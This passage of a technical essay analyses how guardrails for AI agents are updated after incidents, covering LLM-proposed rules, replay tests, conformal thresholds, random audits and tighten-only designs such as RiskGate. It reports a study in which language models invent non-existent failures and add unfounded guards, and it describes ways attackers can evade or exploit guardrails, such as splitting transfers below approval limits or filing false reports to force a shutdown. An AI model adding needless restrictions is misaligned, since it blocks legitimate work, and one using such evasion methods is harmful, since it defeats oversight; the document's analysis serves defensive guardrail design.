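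A rebuild may also loosen the policy, because LiSA learns permissions as well as restrictions. Both of the paper's example broad policies are permissions. One allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information, with 170 confirmations and two contradictions. An operator can require more evidence for permissions than for restrictions, but Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this controls the balance between the two kinds of error. Even if the threshold were too high for any permission to pass, local rules could still recommend allowing an action.

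### Guards against failures that never happened

LiSA starts from a reported mistake, but a language model that searches logs for problems to fix may find one where none exists. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Guardrails* with records of a simple board game. They gave five models sets of twelve short games, with every move labeled "legal", and asked each model to choose from a menu of four guards. One guard would block "a special-rule violation", but the games contained no such violation. Each model made 12 attempts, 60 in total.

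The models chose this guard in none of the 60 attempts when the moves had no noticeable pattern, but in 15 when a few games happened to include repeated moves to the same square. Their stated reason was that playing the same square twice broke a rule, but that rule comes from other board games and did not apply in this one. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two models never made the mistake. In a control test with real violations, the models chose the guard in all 60 attempts, so they could identify when it was needed.

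Wang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Attempts that invented a failure |
|---|---|
| Repeated squares, an instruction to remove "failures", no statement that the rules are complete | 15 of 60 |
| Other patterns, such as moves in the same column | 0 of 180 |
| A note that the labels cover every rule of the game | 0 of 60 |
| A neutral instruction to propose the guards that the games warrant | 0 of 60 |

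In these single attempts, the mistake occurred only when a pattern resembled a familiar rule, it was unclear whether other rules existed, and the instruction assumed something had gone wrong. An operator who asks a model to "fix the failures in this log" may easily create all three conditions. A result of 0 in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the safer instructions may not eliminate the problem.

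In a further experiment, the models could add guards over four rounds but not remove them. The instruction no longer assumed failures, and each prompt included the result that all twelve games were free of failures. A judge program accepted any guard that did not lower the number of failure-free games. The unfounded guard appeared in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. The pressure to keep adding guards seems to have replaced the pressure from the original instruction.

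Wang and colleagues also tried stricter acceptance rules on games that included some real failures. When each proposal had to improve the score, the unfounded guard was still accepted twice, because the models had bundled it with useful ones. The most effective rule required the model to cite a game for each guard, and software checked that the guard would remove a failure in that game. Under this rule, none of the 60 runs accepted the unfounded guard, and all of them adopted the two guards they needed. For a safety policy, this suggests testing each rule separately and confirming the incident behind it without relying on the model that proposed the rule. But outside a board game, software often can't determine whether an action was harmful, so a person may have to confirm it.

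The result comes from one artificial game and mostly from one model. An attempt to reproduce it with defences against attacks on agents found no clear effect. In the first version, 59 of 60 runs added a defence when there was supposedly no attack, but some of the "harmless" text contained real attack instructions. After the researchers corrected this and another flaw, 12 of 60 runs added a defence when the text included security terms, against 9 of 60 when it did not, a difference that chance could explain. The invented guard in the board game also had no effect on play, though a real rule based on the models' explanation would have blocked legal moves.

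### Replaying past cases

A confirmed incident is a reason to tighten the policy, but it can't show what else a new rule would block, so the rule can be tested by replaying logged cases. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice-handling system, Agent Gym, in which such tests are part of writing each rule. Its rules correct an agent's output instead of blocking its actions, but the same procedure could test a guardrail rule.

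An expert describes a mistake in plain English, and a language model proposes the conditions under which a correction should apply. Software then takes the proposed rule through three checks:

1. **Format:** the rule must follow the required structure.
2. **Target match:** the rule must apply to the case that the expert described. If it does not, the language model broadens the conditions.
3. **Collateral matches:** the software applies the rule to a sample of past cases. If it also matches cases it should not, the language model adds conditions, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts.

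The cycle runs up to three times. If collateral matches remain after that, the expert sees a warning. A person must approve each rule before it takes effect, and the system first saves a copy of the existing rules so that someone can restore them. Ordinary program code enforces the checks, so the language model can't skip them. Because the matching uses fixed operations such as "equals" and "contains", it gives the same result every time.

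Suppose an operator uses this procedure for the deleted-branch incident and tests the rule "block every `git push`" on 3,000 logged commands (the numbers are invented). The rule matches the harmful deletion and 400 other commands, nearly all harmless. The language model narrows it to "block every push that deletes a branch", which leaves nine other matches. Seven are clean-ups that users had asked for, and two are harmful deletions that nobody had reported.

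If the model adds the name of the deleted branch as a condition, all nine matches disappear and the replay looks perfect, but the rule then blocks little more than one exact command and misses the two unreported deletions. A program can always remove collateral matches by adding conditions, because each one makes the rule match fewer cases. Someone should therefore judge the matches before the program narrows the rule. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues report no error rates for the rules their system produced, so it is unclear how often automatic narrowing goes too far.

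### What a clean replay can rule out

Suppose we replay 300 harmless past actions through a new rule and it blocks none of them. If the rule wrongly blocks a fraction p of harmless actions, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is 4.9%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the replay can rule out false-block rates above about 1% but not lower ones. In a system with 100,000 harmless actions a day, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false blocks a day.

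More generally, if a replay of n harmless cases finds no false blocks, the highest rate that remains plausible is about 3/n.

| Harmless cases replayed, none blocked | Highest plausible false-block rate | False blocks per day at 100,000 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Large replays of explicit rules take little compute, and people have to review only the decisions that change. In the fictional change record for the payroll rule, the replay covered 30,000 emails, but people had to judge only the 11 newly blocked and 26 newly escalated ones. Nine of the 11 blocked emails were harmless, which gives a false-block rate of 0.03% across the replay, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.014% to 0.057%. If a language model applies the policy, every replayed case requires a call to the model.

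Evidence about missed harms is much harder to collect. The payroll rule stopped the original email and four variants. Even if these five were a random sample of future leaks, the miss rate could be as high as 45% by the same calculation. They are not, because whoever wrote the variants knew about the rule or the incident. The operator needs more harmful examples, and replaying more ordinary email would not provide them.

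The 3/n rule also assumes that the logged cases are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred runs of the same nightly job are weak evidence about what other users do. Even when the cases are representative, an average can hide a problem concentrated in one category. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, examined a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories. A guardrail rule could have a low false-block rate overall and still stop much of one department's work.

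### Using the same cases twice

The calculation for 300 clean cases applies only if the operator chose the rule before seeing the results. If a program tries several rules on the same cases and keeps the one that looks best, a clean result is weaker evidence. A rule with an actual false-block rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of looking clean on 300 cases. Among 20 such rules, the chance that at least one looks clean is 63% if their errors are independent.

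An operator can correct for this if the program chooses from a fixed list of N rules. With 95% confidence, any rule on the list that looks clean on n cases has a false-block rate of at most about ln(20N)/n. For 300 cases, this limit is 1% for one rule, 2% for 20, and 3.3% for 1,140, which is the number of three-predicate combinations if AutoSpec has 20 predicates. The limit holds however the program searches the list, provided that nobody used the 300 cases to draw up the list. Building rules from a small vocabulary helps because it keeps N small. A language model that writes free text can choose from so many rules that the limit is too high to offer much protection.

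Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a related result for learning systems and show that reusing a small test set can exaggerate a model's improvement. In their experiment, which used synthetic grid puzzles rather than guardrails, a program designed to exploit the test proposed changes to a prediction model and received only a score for each, based on the same 200 cases. After 8,000 scores, the model's apparent improvement exceeded its improvement on fresh cases by 3.24, about twice the 1.64 that their theory allows for sampling error. The gap exceeded that allowance in all 20 runs.

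Several changes kept the gap below the limit. Scoring each proposal on a fresh subsample reduced the gap to 1.37. It fell to zero when the researchers rounded the scores, released only one score, or used the Ladder, a method that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. The program also stayed within the limit in every run with 3,200 or more test cases, though it exceeded the limit in every run with up to 800.

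A program that revises its policy after every incident could go through many versions in a year, even though few operators would try 8,000 versions of a rule on purpose. Besides using a score, Agent Gym's loop narrows each rule to avoid particular past cases, so a clean result on those cases is partly due to the narrowing. A final replay on cases the loop has not used would give a fairer estimate.

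Those cases should also come from different tasks. Dai and Wang had 642 recorded failures from 382 tasks, often several from the same task. They used the failures from 282 tasks to write AgentGuard's rules and those from the other 100 to test them. If they had split the individual failures at random, the rules could have done well in the test by fitting details of tasks that had also been used to write them.

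Operators may also keep adding cases until the result looks good. With an ordinary significance test, someone who keeps checking the result after every new case indefinitely is certain to get a false positive eventually. Zhou and colleagues use a test that stays valid no matter when the operator stops. It works like a series of bets against a claim, with payouts set so that the bettor can't expect to make money if the claim is true.

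Suppose an operator is testing the claim that a new rule falsely blocks at least 1% of harmless actions, and bets that the true rate is 0.2%. The stake starts at 1. Each harmless action that the rule allows multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each false block multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can reject the claim as soon as it does. Reaching 20 takes 373 harmless actions without a false block, and about 200 more for each false block.

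Showing that a rule rarely blocks harmless work takes hundreds or thousands of cases, but finding a serious fault can take far fewer. When Zhou and colleagues planted a weakness in a system that answers science questions, an auditor who knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 cases to establish it. If the operator edits the rule during the test, the stake has to start again at 1, and the test has to use cases that played no part in the edit.

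## Adjusting a numeric threshold from feedback

If a guardrail's detector already tends to give harmful actions higher risk scores than harmless ones, lowering the threshold a little after an incident may be enough, without adding a rule. Raising the threshold again after a quiet period lets through some of the work that the lower setting blocked. A one-line formula from adaptive conformal inference can make both adjustments automatically. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published this method in 2021 to keep a predictor's error rate close to a chosen level.

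### One small step per action

After each action, the rule sets

new threshold = old threshold − η(e − α).

Here e is 1 if the guardrail has just missed a harm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of missed harms, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a missed harm lowers the threshold by 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. Any other action raises it by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so it takes 99 actions without a missed harm to undo one incident. On balance, the threshold falls if the guardrail misses more than one harm per 100 actions and rises if it misses fewer.

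Adding up the updates over T actions with M missed harms gives

last threshold = first threshold − η(M − αT),

and therefore

M/T = α + (first threshold − last threshold)/(ηT).

The average missed-harm rate M/T can be far above α only if the threshold has fallen a long way, and there is a limit to how far it can fall. At a threshold of 0 or below, the guardrail blocks everything, so no harm gets through and the threshold rises again. Each incident lowers the threshold by 0.0495, so it can't fall below −0.0495. If it starts at 0.5, it can fall by at most 0.5495. Over 10,000 actions, M/T is at most 0.01 + 0.5495/(0.05 × 10,000), or about 1.11%.

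This holds for any sequence of actions, even one chosen by an attacker. Opoku and Banahene (2026, *PromptShift-CRC*) prove the same kind of bound for a more elaborate method, which gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. The bound is the same for every choice of weights. In their experiments with small language models, every online method reached the target, and the weighting had no consistent advantage over simpler versions that use only recent prompts.

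Meeting the bound therefore doesn't show that a guardrail's detector is good. Suppose 5% of actions are harmful and the detector gives every action a random score between 0 and 1. The rule would settle near a threshold of 0.2, which lets through a fifth of the harmful actions, or 1% of all actions, as intended. But the guardrail would also block 80% of the harmless actions, because the formula doesn't account for false blocks.

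The bound also depends on letting the threshold go below 0. A programmer might stop it at 0 because no risk score is negative. One blocked action would then raise the threshold from 0 to 0.0005, a harmful action with a score of 0 would get through, and the threshold would return to 0. An attacker who could produce such scores might succeed on every second action. Under the original rule, the harmful action would lower the threshold to −0.049, and the guardrail would block the next 99 actions. A cap at the top does not weaken the upper bound, because it can only make the guardrail stricter. It is also useful when harm is rarer than the target. Without a cap, the threshold would climb past 1 and keep rising, and it would then take many incidents to bring it back into range.

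### What the average leaves open

The target is the share of all actions, not just harmful ones, that are missed harms. If 20 in 1,000 emails are harmful, a guardrail that lets half of them through meets a 1% target. The rule also loosens a guardrail that is stopping nearly all harm, raising the threshold until harms get through about once in 100 actions or nothing is left to block. Over 10,000 actions, the rule therefore allows about 100 missed harms. An operator who finds that unacceptable can set α to 0.0001, but it then takes 9,999 actions without a missed harm to reverse the tightening from one incident.

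The bound is also loose at the beginning. It allows 0.01T + 10.99 missed harms in T actions, so the first eleven actions could all be harmful and get through. Larger steps shorten this period. With η = 0.5, the guardrail could miss at most the first two, but a single incident would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.005 and stop almost all work.

The formula also doesn't measure how bad a harm is, since e is 1 for both a misdirected newsletter and a leaked customer database. Suppose we rate each loss from 0 to 1. One agent causes a loss of 0.01 with every action, and another causes a loss of 1 with one action in 100 and none otherwise. Both average 0.01, but in the worst 1% of actions the average loss is 0.01 for the first agent and 1 for the second. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents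 a way to control the average loss among the worst outcomes.

They keep the simple update but replace the loss with

c + (loss − c)/(1 − β) if the loss exceeds a cutoff c, and c otherwise.

If the operator cares about the worst 5% of outcomes, β is 0.95, and everything above the cutoff counts twenty times. A second procedure adjusts c as losses come in. Convergence is slower than for the ordinary average. The possible excess over the target shrinks with 1/√T instead of 1/T, so 100 times as many actions reduce it by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The operator also needs a severity rating for every outcome, and the result still applies only over the long run.

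### Setting thresholds from labelled cases

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold before deployment. The operator collects n past cases with known outcomes and picks the highest threshold for which

(missed harms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next, unknown case as a missed harm. With 999 cases and a 1% target, a threshold qualifies if it misses at most nine harms. With 99 cases it must miss none, and with fewer than 99 no threshold qualifies, because the smallest possible target is 1/(n + 1). If the next case comes from the same mix as the old ones, the probability that it is a missed harm is at most α, even if the detector is poor. This condition, called exchangeability, means that the order of the cases carries no information, and it fails when attackers change their methods.

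Even when the condition holds, an overall limit can hide failures in one kind of case. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. Target fields, which determine where an action goes, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of all fields in the paper's tests. If every violation falls on target fields, a 1% limit across all fields allows violations in about 8% of them (1%/0.12). On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, a guardrail with an overall limit of 10% had a violation rate of only 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked target field.

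Rahman and colleagues therefore give each role its own limit and threshold, and apply the formula separately to each role's fields. When a field's score is too high, the guardrail restores a trusted value if there is one and otherwise abstains or escalates, leaving the rest of the tool call intact.

Each limit needs its own data. The researchers had 145 to 531 labelled target fields for each of six language models, enough to support a 1% limit. Fields containing credentials were much rarer. They repeated the calibration on 20 splits of the data, and a split had at most 22 such fields for any model and sometimes none. Even for the model with the most data, the smallest limit they could certify for credentials averaged 6.7%. The method pools such rare roles into one high-risk group, which brings back some of the averaging it was meant to remove.

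At a 1% limit, the role-specific thresholds kept violations in target fields at or below 0.3% for all six models. The single-threshold alternatives either exceeded the limit, reaching 21.2% in one case, or reduced the paper's measure of useful work to 0.4% for one model. Useful work was also low with role-specific thresholds, at 9.4% to 14.9%. A deployed guardrail would probably perform worse, because it could not read the attacker's goal as the detector in this comparison could.

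### A limit that holds at every moment

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model. An automatic check looks for errors such as wrong dosages, and the hospital's contract says that no more than 5% of released answers may fail it. The limit applies continuously. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would breach the contract even if the average later fell below 5%. Khosravi and Huo sort earlier methods by the kind of guarantee they give, and most do not fit this contract:

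| Guarantee | What it promises | Example | If the data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | The threshold meets the target on new cases like the old ones | Conformal risk control | No longer applies |
| Long-run average | The average over the whole deployment approaches the target | Adaptive conformal inference | Still holds |
| One moment | At any single time, the chance of an error is near the target | Conformal methods that reweight old cases | Holds approximately |
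| Anytime | With high probability, the error rate stays within a limit at all times at once | Conformal Selective Acting | Holds, with an allowance for drift |

An anytime-valid monitor uses the same kind of bet as the sequential test of a new rule, but it runs throughout deployment and keeps a separate stake for each of several possible thresholds. Only answers that would be released at a given threshold affect its stake. The monitor certifies a threshold once its stake is high enough. The system releases nothing until at least one threshold is certified, and then releases answers at the most permissive certified threshold.

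Khosravi and Huo use 15 thresholds. By their formulas, with that many thresholds, a 5% limit and a 5% error probability, the first certificate takes about 2,200 consecutive answers without a failure. The guarantee also includes a margin above 5% that shrinks as the system releases more answers. A strict 5% limit would be impossible to guarantee from the first answer onwards, because a wrong first answer makes the failure rate 100%.

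The experiments covered 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks, another 160 streams with deliberately difficult shifts, and 10,300 rounds with models that kept learning during deployment. Khosravi and Huo report that, of the ten methods they compared directly, only theirs met its guarantee and kept releasing answers in every setting. An automatic check supplied the outcome of every answer, including those the system held back. If the hospital had such a check before release, it could hold back every answer that fails, so the method is most useful when the result arrives later.

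### When the new data are harder

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how a filter tuned on one kind of data performs on another. Language models extracted names from text or answered questions, and the filter withheld answers with low confidence scores. In some runs, Kotte tuned the filter on news articles and applied it to social media posts. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released answers, but the models' average error on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%.

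| Method | Runs over the target | How the other runs met it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 | Refused nearly everything |
| Adaptive threshold | 14 of 16 | Refused nearly everything |
| Anytime-valid monitor with full feedback | 0 of 16 | Refused practically everything |

The monitor kept to the target in all 16 runs only because it released essentially no answers. Some refusal was unavoidable. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Even a perfect detector can release only the 600 correct answers and 66 wrong ones before errors exceed 10%, so it has to hold back 334. In general, with an error rate of μ and a target of α, a filter must refuse at least

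(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all answers. Kotte attributes the total refusal to this minimum, but the minimum was as low as 33% in some runs. Weak confidence scores and the caution built into the test probably account for the rest. When Kotte relaxed the target to 40% for one model, the monitor released 56% of its answers on social media posts and stayed within the target.

The adaptive result is poor evidence about the online rule derived above. In Kotte's printed formula, an error lowers the confidence an answer needs for release, so the filter becomes more lenient after each mistake. The results fit this reading. In eight of the 16 runs, the adaptive filter refused 10% of answers or fewer, although it needed to refuse at least a third.

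With the sign corrected, the filter would refuse more but would probably still miss the target in most runs, because the rule limits wrong releases as a share of all answers, while the target applies to their share of released answers. For example, if a filter releases 50 of 100 answers and 10 of those 50 are wrong, wrong releases make up 10% of all answers but 20% of released answers.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

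Kotte's monitor received the correct result for every answer, including those it refused. A guardrail for agents rarely has this information. If it blocks an email, nobody finds out whether the email would have caused harm.

The basic online rule can run without these outcomes because it requires only reports of missed harms. But e = 0 can then mean that the guardrail allowed a harmless action, correctly blocked a harmful one, wrongly blocked a harmless one, or missed a harm that nobody reported. The threshold rises by 0.0005 in each case. If people report only half of the missed harms, keeping the reported rate at 1% leaves an actual rate of about 2%. And if the last 100 blocks were all mistakes, the threshold rises no faster than if they were all justified. Under this rule, the only way to find out that a higher threshold is dangerous is to reach it and let a harm through.

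Kotte offers a proof that feedback on released outputs alone is not enough. Suppose a monitor must ensure, with high probability, that the error rate among released outputs never exceeds the target. An adversary can wait for the first release and make that output wrong, which puts the rate at 100%. The monitor can meet the requirement only by almost never releasing anything.

The proof rules out the strict promise even with full feedback, which Kotte concludes is the solution. The adversary's strategy works equally well against a monitor that knows every past outcome, because the monitor still has to decide on each release before it learns the result. Full feedback does provide evidence about a more permissive threshold before the system has released anything at that threshold. It also supports a weaker promise about the expected error rate, with a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates.

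### Filling the gap with random audits

An operator can estimate missing outcomes by having people review a random sample of actions. Suppose a guardrail allows 10,000 actions a day, and reviewers examine each with 2% probability. If they find three harmful actions, each counts as 1/0.02 = 50, for an estimate of 150. The estimate is unbiased because every harmful action has a 2% chance of counting as 50 and otherwise counts as 0, which averages to 1. It is still rough, because three finds are compatible with anything from about 30 to 440 harmful actions. The operator can't scale up incident reports this way, because nobody knows how likely a given harm is to be reported. Reviewing a random sample of blocked actions gives an estimate of false blocks without anyone having to carry the actions out.

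Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weighting to adjust a threshold. An AI system proposes decisions, each with a confidence score. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the others at random. Raising this threshold makes the process stricter, because more decisions go to the expert. Each time the expert finds an error, the threshold changes by

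η(1 − π − α)/π,

where π is the probability that the expert would review that decision and α is the share of the AI's errors that may escape review. With α = 10%, a 5% chance of a spot check and η = 0.01, there are two possible steps:

- An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.85/0.05 = 0.17.
- An error found in a compulsory review, where π = 1, lowers it by 0.001.

The first step is so large because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors, most of which nobody reviewed. Correct decisions do not change the threshold, so unlike under the basic rule, a quiet period does not loosen the process.

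Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n,

where γ is the spot-check probability and n the expected number of AI errors. In the example this is 120/n. It takes 1,200 errors to get within ten percentage points of the target and 12,000 to get within one. For a system that makes one error in 1,000 decisions, 1,200 errors means 1.2 million decisions. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and propose a different error measure for such cases. The proof holds for any confidence scores, but poor scores mean more reviews. In experiments that included screening harmful requests to language models, the methods needed substantially fewer reviews than the baselines.

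The proof also assumes that the expert recognises every error. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, people stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers randomly overlook half of the errors they review, a 10% target leaves 10% of errors unreviewed and another 45% reviewed but overlooked, so 55% get through.

### Guardrails without a risk score

Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust. A language model that acts as judge may answer only "block" or "allow", and many providers do not reveal the probabilities behind the answer. The operator can then change only the system prompt, the model's written instructions. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless requests while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

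Their simpler procedure, CPS, works in three steps:

1. A program writes a fixed set of prompts from training examples.
2. It tests each prompt on labelled attacks that it did not use for writing, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate.
3. Among the prompts whose confidence limit is low enough, it chooses the one that passes the most harmless requests. If no prompt qualifies, it chooses none.

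Testing more prompts requires more evidence for each. With a 5% limit on missed attacks and a 5% chance of a false certificate, a prompt tested alone has to stop 59 attacks out of 59. If it is one of 20 candidates, it has to stop 117 out of 117.

A second procedure, CRISP, uses the results of earlier prompts to write better ones. This could make it overfit to the test attacks, so it receives very little information about them. It first uses the training data to predict an upper limit on the miss rate. If the test attacks support the prediction, CRISP receives only confirmation of that. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure for the miss rate, and the search stops after a fixed number of these figures.

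Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on four datasets covering prompt injection (instructions hidden in content), leaks of the system prompt and disclosure of sensitive information. The selected prompts consistently stayed within the limit on new test cases. The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same mix as the test attacks, and it applies only to the judge model used in the test. An auditor can read the selected prompt and rerun the test, but some of the wording may be there only because it improved the results. A certified prompt also isn't necessarily stricter than the old one.

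### Can anyone audit a moving threshold?

The basic online rule is unusually easy to check. With the numbers used above, the threshold after T actions and M reported missed harms is

0.5 + 0.0005T − 0.05M,

provided that it has not hit a cap. After 1,000 actions and eight reports it must be 0.60, and any other value in the log is wrong. The order of the incidents makes no difference. If investigators later find that one of the eight reports was mistaken, the operator can undo its effect by adding 0.05 to the current threshold.

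But the formula gives no reason that a person would recognise. The threshold would be the same whether the eight reports concerned leaked salary files or misdirected newsletters. Suppose the guardrail blocks an employee's email with a score of 0.58 in the morning, when the threshold is 0.57, and allows an identical one after lunch, when it is 0.59. The decision changed only because 40 other actions went by without a reported harm. Those actions had nothing to do with the email, and the employee could not have used them to predict either decision.

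People can approve the rule for adjusting the threshold, including its target, step size, starting value, cap and definition of a missed harm, even though nobody can authorise a new policy version after every action. A reviewer can question the reasons for these choices. For instance, a target of 0.01 means that the organisation accepts roughly one missed harm in every 100 actions, which a manager may hesitate to approve.

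Recalculating the threshold also confirms only that the arithmetic is correct. Eleven false incident reports in a row would lower it from 0.5 to below 0 and stop all work. An attacker who got an agent to perform 1,000 harmless actions would raise it by 0.5, and the log would contain 1,000 correctly calculated updates. An unchanged threshold can become stricter or looser when the underlying model changes, as the study of frozen probes found. An operator could prevent harmless traffic from loosening the guardrail by removing the upward step, but the threshold would then stay lower after each incident until someone raised it.

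## Policies that can only tighten, and how they are relaxed

Without its upward step, the online rule would be a tighten-only policy. Several recent designs for AI agents restrict automatic changes in this way. The case for this is that attackers can exploit automatic relaxation, a missed harm can be worse than a false block, and software can easily verify a change in one direction.

### The argument for a one-way policy

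A patient attacker can exploit a policy that relaxes after good behaviour. Under the two-way rule, an email with a score of 0.58 gets past a threshold of 0.50 after 161 harmless actions.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, add that a looser limit can also hide the problem. Their system, RiskGate, measures how far an agent's recent mix of tool calls has drifted from a reference mix, and calculates a safety margin:

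(limit − drift)/limit.

With a drift of 0.080 and a limit of 0.085, the margin is 6%. If an attacker gets the limit raised to 0.160, the margin becomes 50%, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

This is a good argument against relaxing a threshold in response to traffic an attacker can produce. It doesn't apply to relaxing one based on evidence the attacker can't influence, such as a reviewer's findings. A tighten-only policy also doesn't stop an attacker who learns the threshold and stays just below it. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their argument covers only one class of attack, and they call this principle the weakest theoretical link in their framework.

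They also argue that a person can reverse a false block, but nobody can take back leaked data or a completed fraud. This is often true, but whether to tighten again depends on how many false blocks that would add for each harm it prevents. In the invented email counts from the beginning, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 added about six false blocks for each harm prevented, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 added about 47. If a leak is as bad as 20 false blocks, the first step is worthwhile and the second is not. Severe harm therefore justifies a low threshold, but not one that can never rise, because it may pass the best setting and be unable to return.

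The claim about verification is the best supported. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to its own policy. Software determines whether each change tightens or loosens the policy, regardless of what the proposer claims. A tightening that passes the tests may take effect automatically, but a person must always approve a loosening. This check works only for explicit rules and for thresholds on a fixed detector.

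### How RiskGate restricts itself

RiskGate sends each proposed action through a series of checks, including a kill switch, business rules and a test for drift. Any check can change the decision from "allow" to "block", but not back. A separate check examines the whole plan. In the paper's example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a second person's approval. Each transfer passes on its own, but the plan check blocks the fifth because it would bring the total to $24,000.

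Between decisions, an automatic controller called Autopilot adjusts four settings: the drift limits for transactions and for tool calls, the permitted difference in block rates between groups, and the trigger for the kill switch. It may keep a setting or lower it, but never raise it. It tightens in any of three situations:

- An overall health index, which runs from −1 to 1, falls below 0.3.
- The recent trend suggests that the index will soon reach zero.
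- The system has already exceeded one of its limits.

Each setting has a floor. If Autopilot would have to go below the floor while the system is at the edge of its safe range, it stops the agent and leaves recovery to people. Marín and Chaudhary prove that Autopilot always has a permitted action, but simply because stopping is always permitted. They leave open whether tightening alone can keep an agent working safely.

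RiskGate's design involves two separate guarantees: no stage relaxes a decision, and no setting relaxes over time. Suppose a guardrail's threshold is 0.5 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday. It blocks an email with a score of 0.7 on Monday and allows the same email on Tuesday, even though no stage overturned a block on either day. An auditor can check the first guarantee by reading the decision code. Checking the second requires comparing successive settings and listing every component that can change them.

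### A component that can loosen the policy

A bandit, a learning program that repeatedly chooses among options and favours those that have worked best so far, also controls RiskGate's drift limits. It picks from seven or eight possible limits and can raise or lower the current one. Marín and Chaudhary present it as a way to recover slowly from excessive restriction. They also state that the system can never weaken its own defences, which can't be true if the bandit can raise a limit without a person's approval. The guarantee would hold if Autopilot's latest setting capped the bandit's choices, but the paper describes no such cap.

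The bandit also has to keep trying its less successful options. Suppose one of eight limits scores 0.3 higher than the other seven on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, the bandit would still use one of the other seven in nearly half of all rounds, so the limit in force would regularly go up and down.

The scores themselves fit badly with the caution that the paper describes. Marín and Chaudhary write that they would rather accept false blocks than safety violations, and cite the bandit's rewards as an expression of this:

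| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful action blocked | +1.5 |
| Harmless action allowed | +0.5 |
| Harmful action allowed (missed harm) | −1 |
| Harmless action blocked (false block) | −2 |

The penalty for a false block is twice the penalty for a missed harm, the reverse of the stated preference. When the rewards for correct decisions are also counted, either error leaves the bandit 2.5 points worse off than the correct decision would have. Blocking therefore has the higher expected score only if the action is more likely to be harmful than not.

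With the invented email counts, these rewards add up to 482.5 points at a threshold of 0.8, 410 at 0.5 and 67.5 at 0.3. The bandit would settle on 0.8, which lets half of the harmful emails through. A threshold of 0.5 would score higher than 0.8 only if the penalty for a missed harm were above 13 instead of 1.

Marín and Chaudhary report no quantitative evaluation of RiskGate. Their examples work through the equations with assumed numbers, so nobody knows how often Autopilot would reach a floor or stop an agent, or how many harms it would prevent.

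### Blocking everything after eleven incidents

The main objection to a tighten-only policy is that it accumulates restrictions indefinitely. With the step size used for the online rule, each incident lowers the threshold by 0.0495. If the threshold starts at 0.5 and never rises, it is 0.302 after four incidents. In the email example, a guardrail at about that level blocks 18% of harmless mail. After ten incidents the threshold is 0.005, and after eleven it is below zero, so the guardrail blocks everything.

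The amount of harmless work the agent does between incidents makes no difference, and a mistaken report counts as much as a real leak. A service that performs a million actions a day and misses one harm a week would shut down after eleven weeks, even though its miss rate is one in seven million.

Smaller steps only postpone the problem. The operator could instead multiply the threshold by 0.9 after each incident, so that it never reaches zero, but it would still fall below 0.05 after 22 incidents. A floor helps if the threshold stays there and the system keeps running. If the system shuts down at the floor, as RiskGate can, the shutdown comes sooner. With a floor of 0.3, the fifth incident would already require a threshold below the floor.

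RiskGate could also react to its own tightening. Suppose drift is steady at 0.050 and Autopilot lowers the limit from 0.085 to 0.060. The safety margin drops from 41% to 17%, although the agent has not changed. The smaller margin lowers the health index, which can produce a forecast of a worsening trend and trigger another tightening. Marín and Chaudhary recognise that the forecast can't distinguish real drift from the effect of an intervention, and accept the error because it leads to more caution. But in a policy that can't loosen by itself, such errors can add up until the agent stops.

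### Reports made to force a restriction

The argument for tighten-only policies concerns an attacker who wants to get a harmful action through. Another attacker may want to make the agent useless, for example to damage a competitor. A tighten-only policy makes this second attack easier, because the eleven unchecked false reports needed to stop all work can come months apart.

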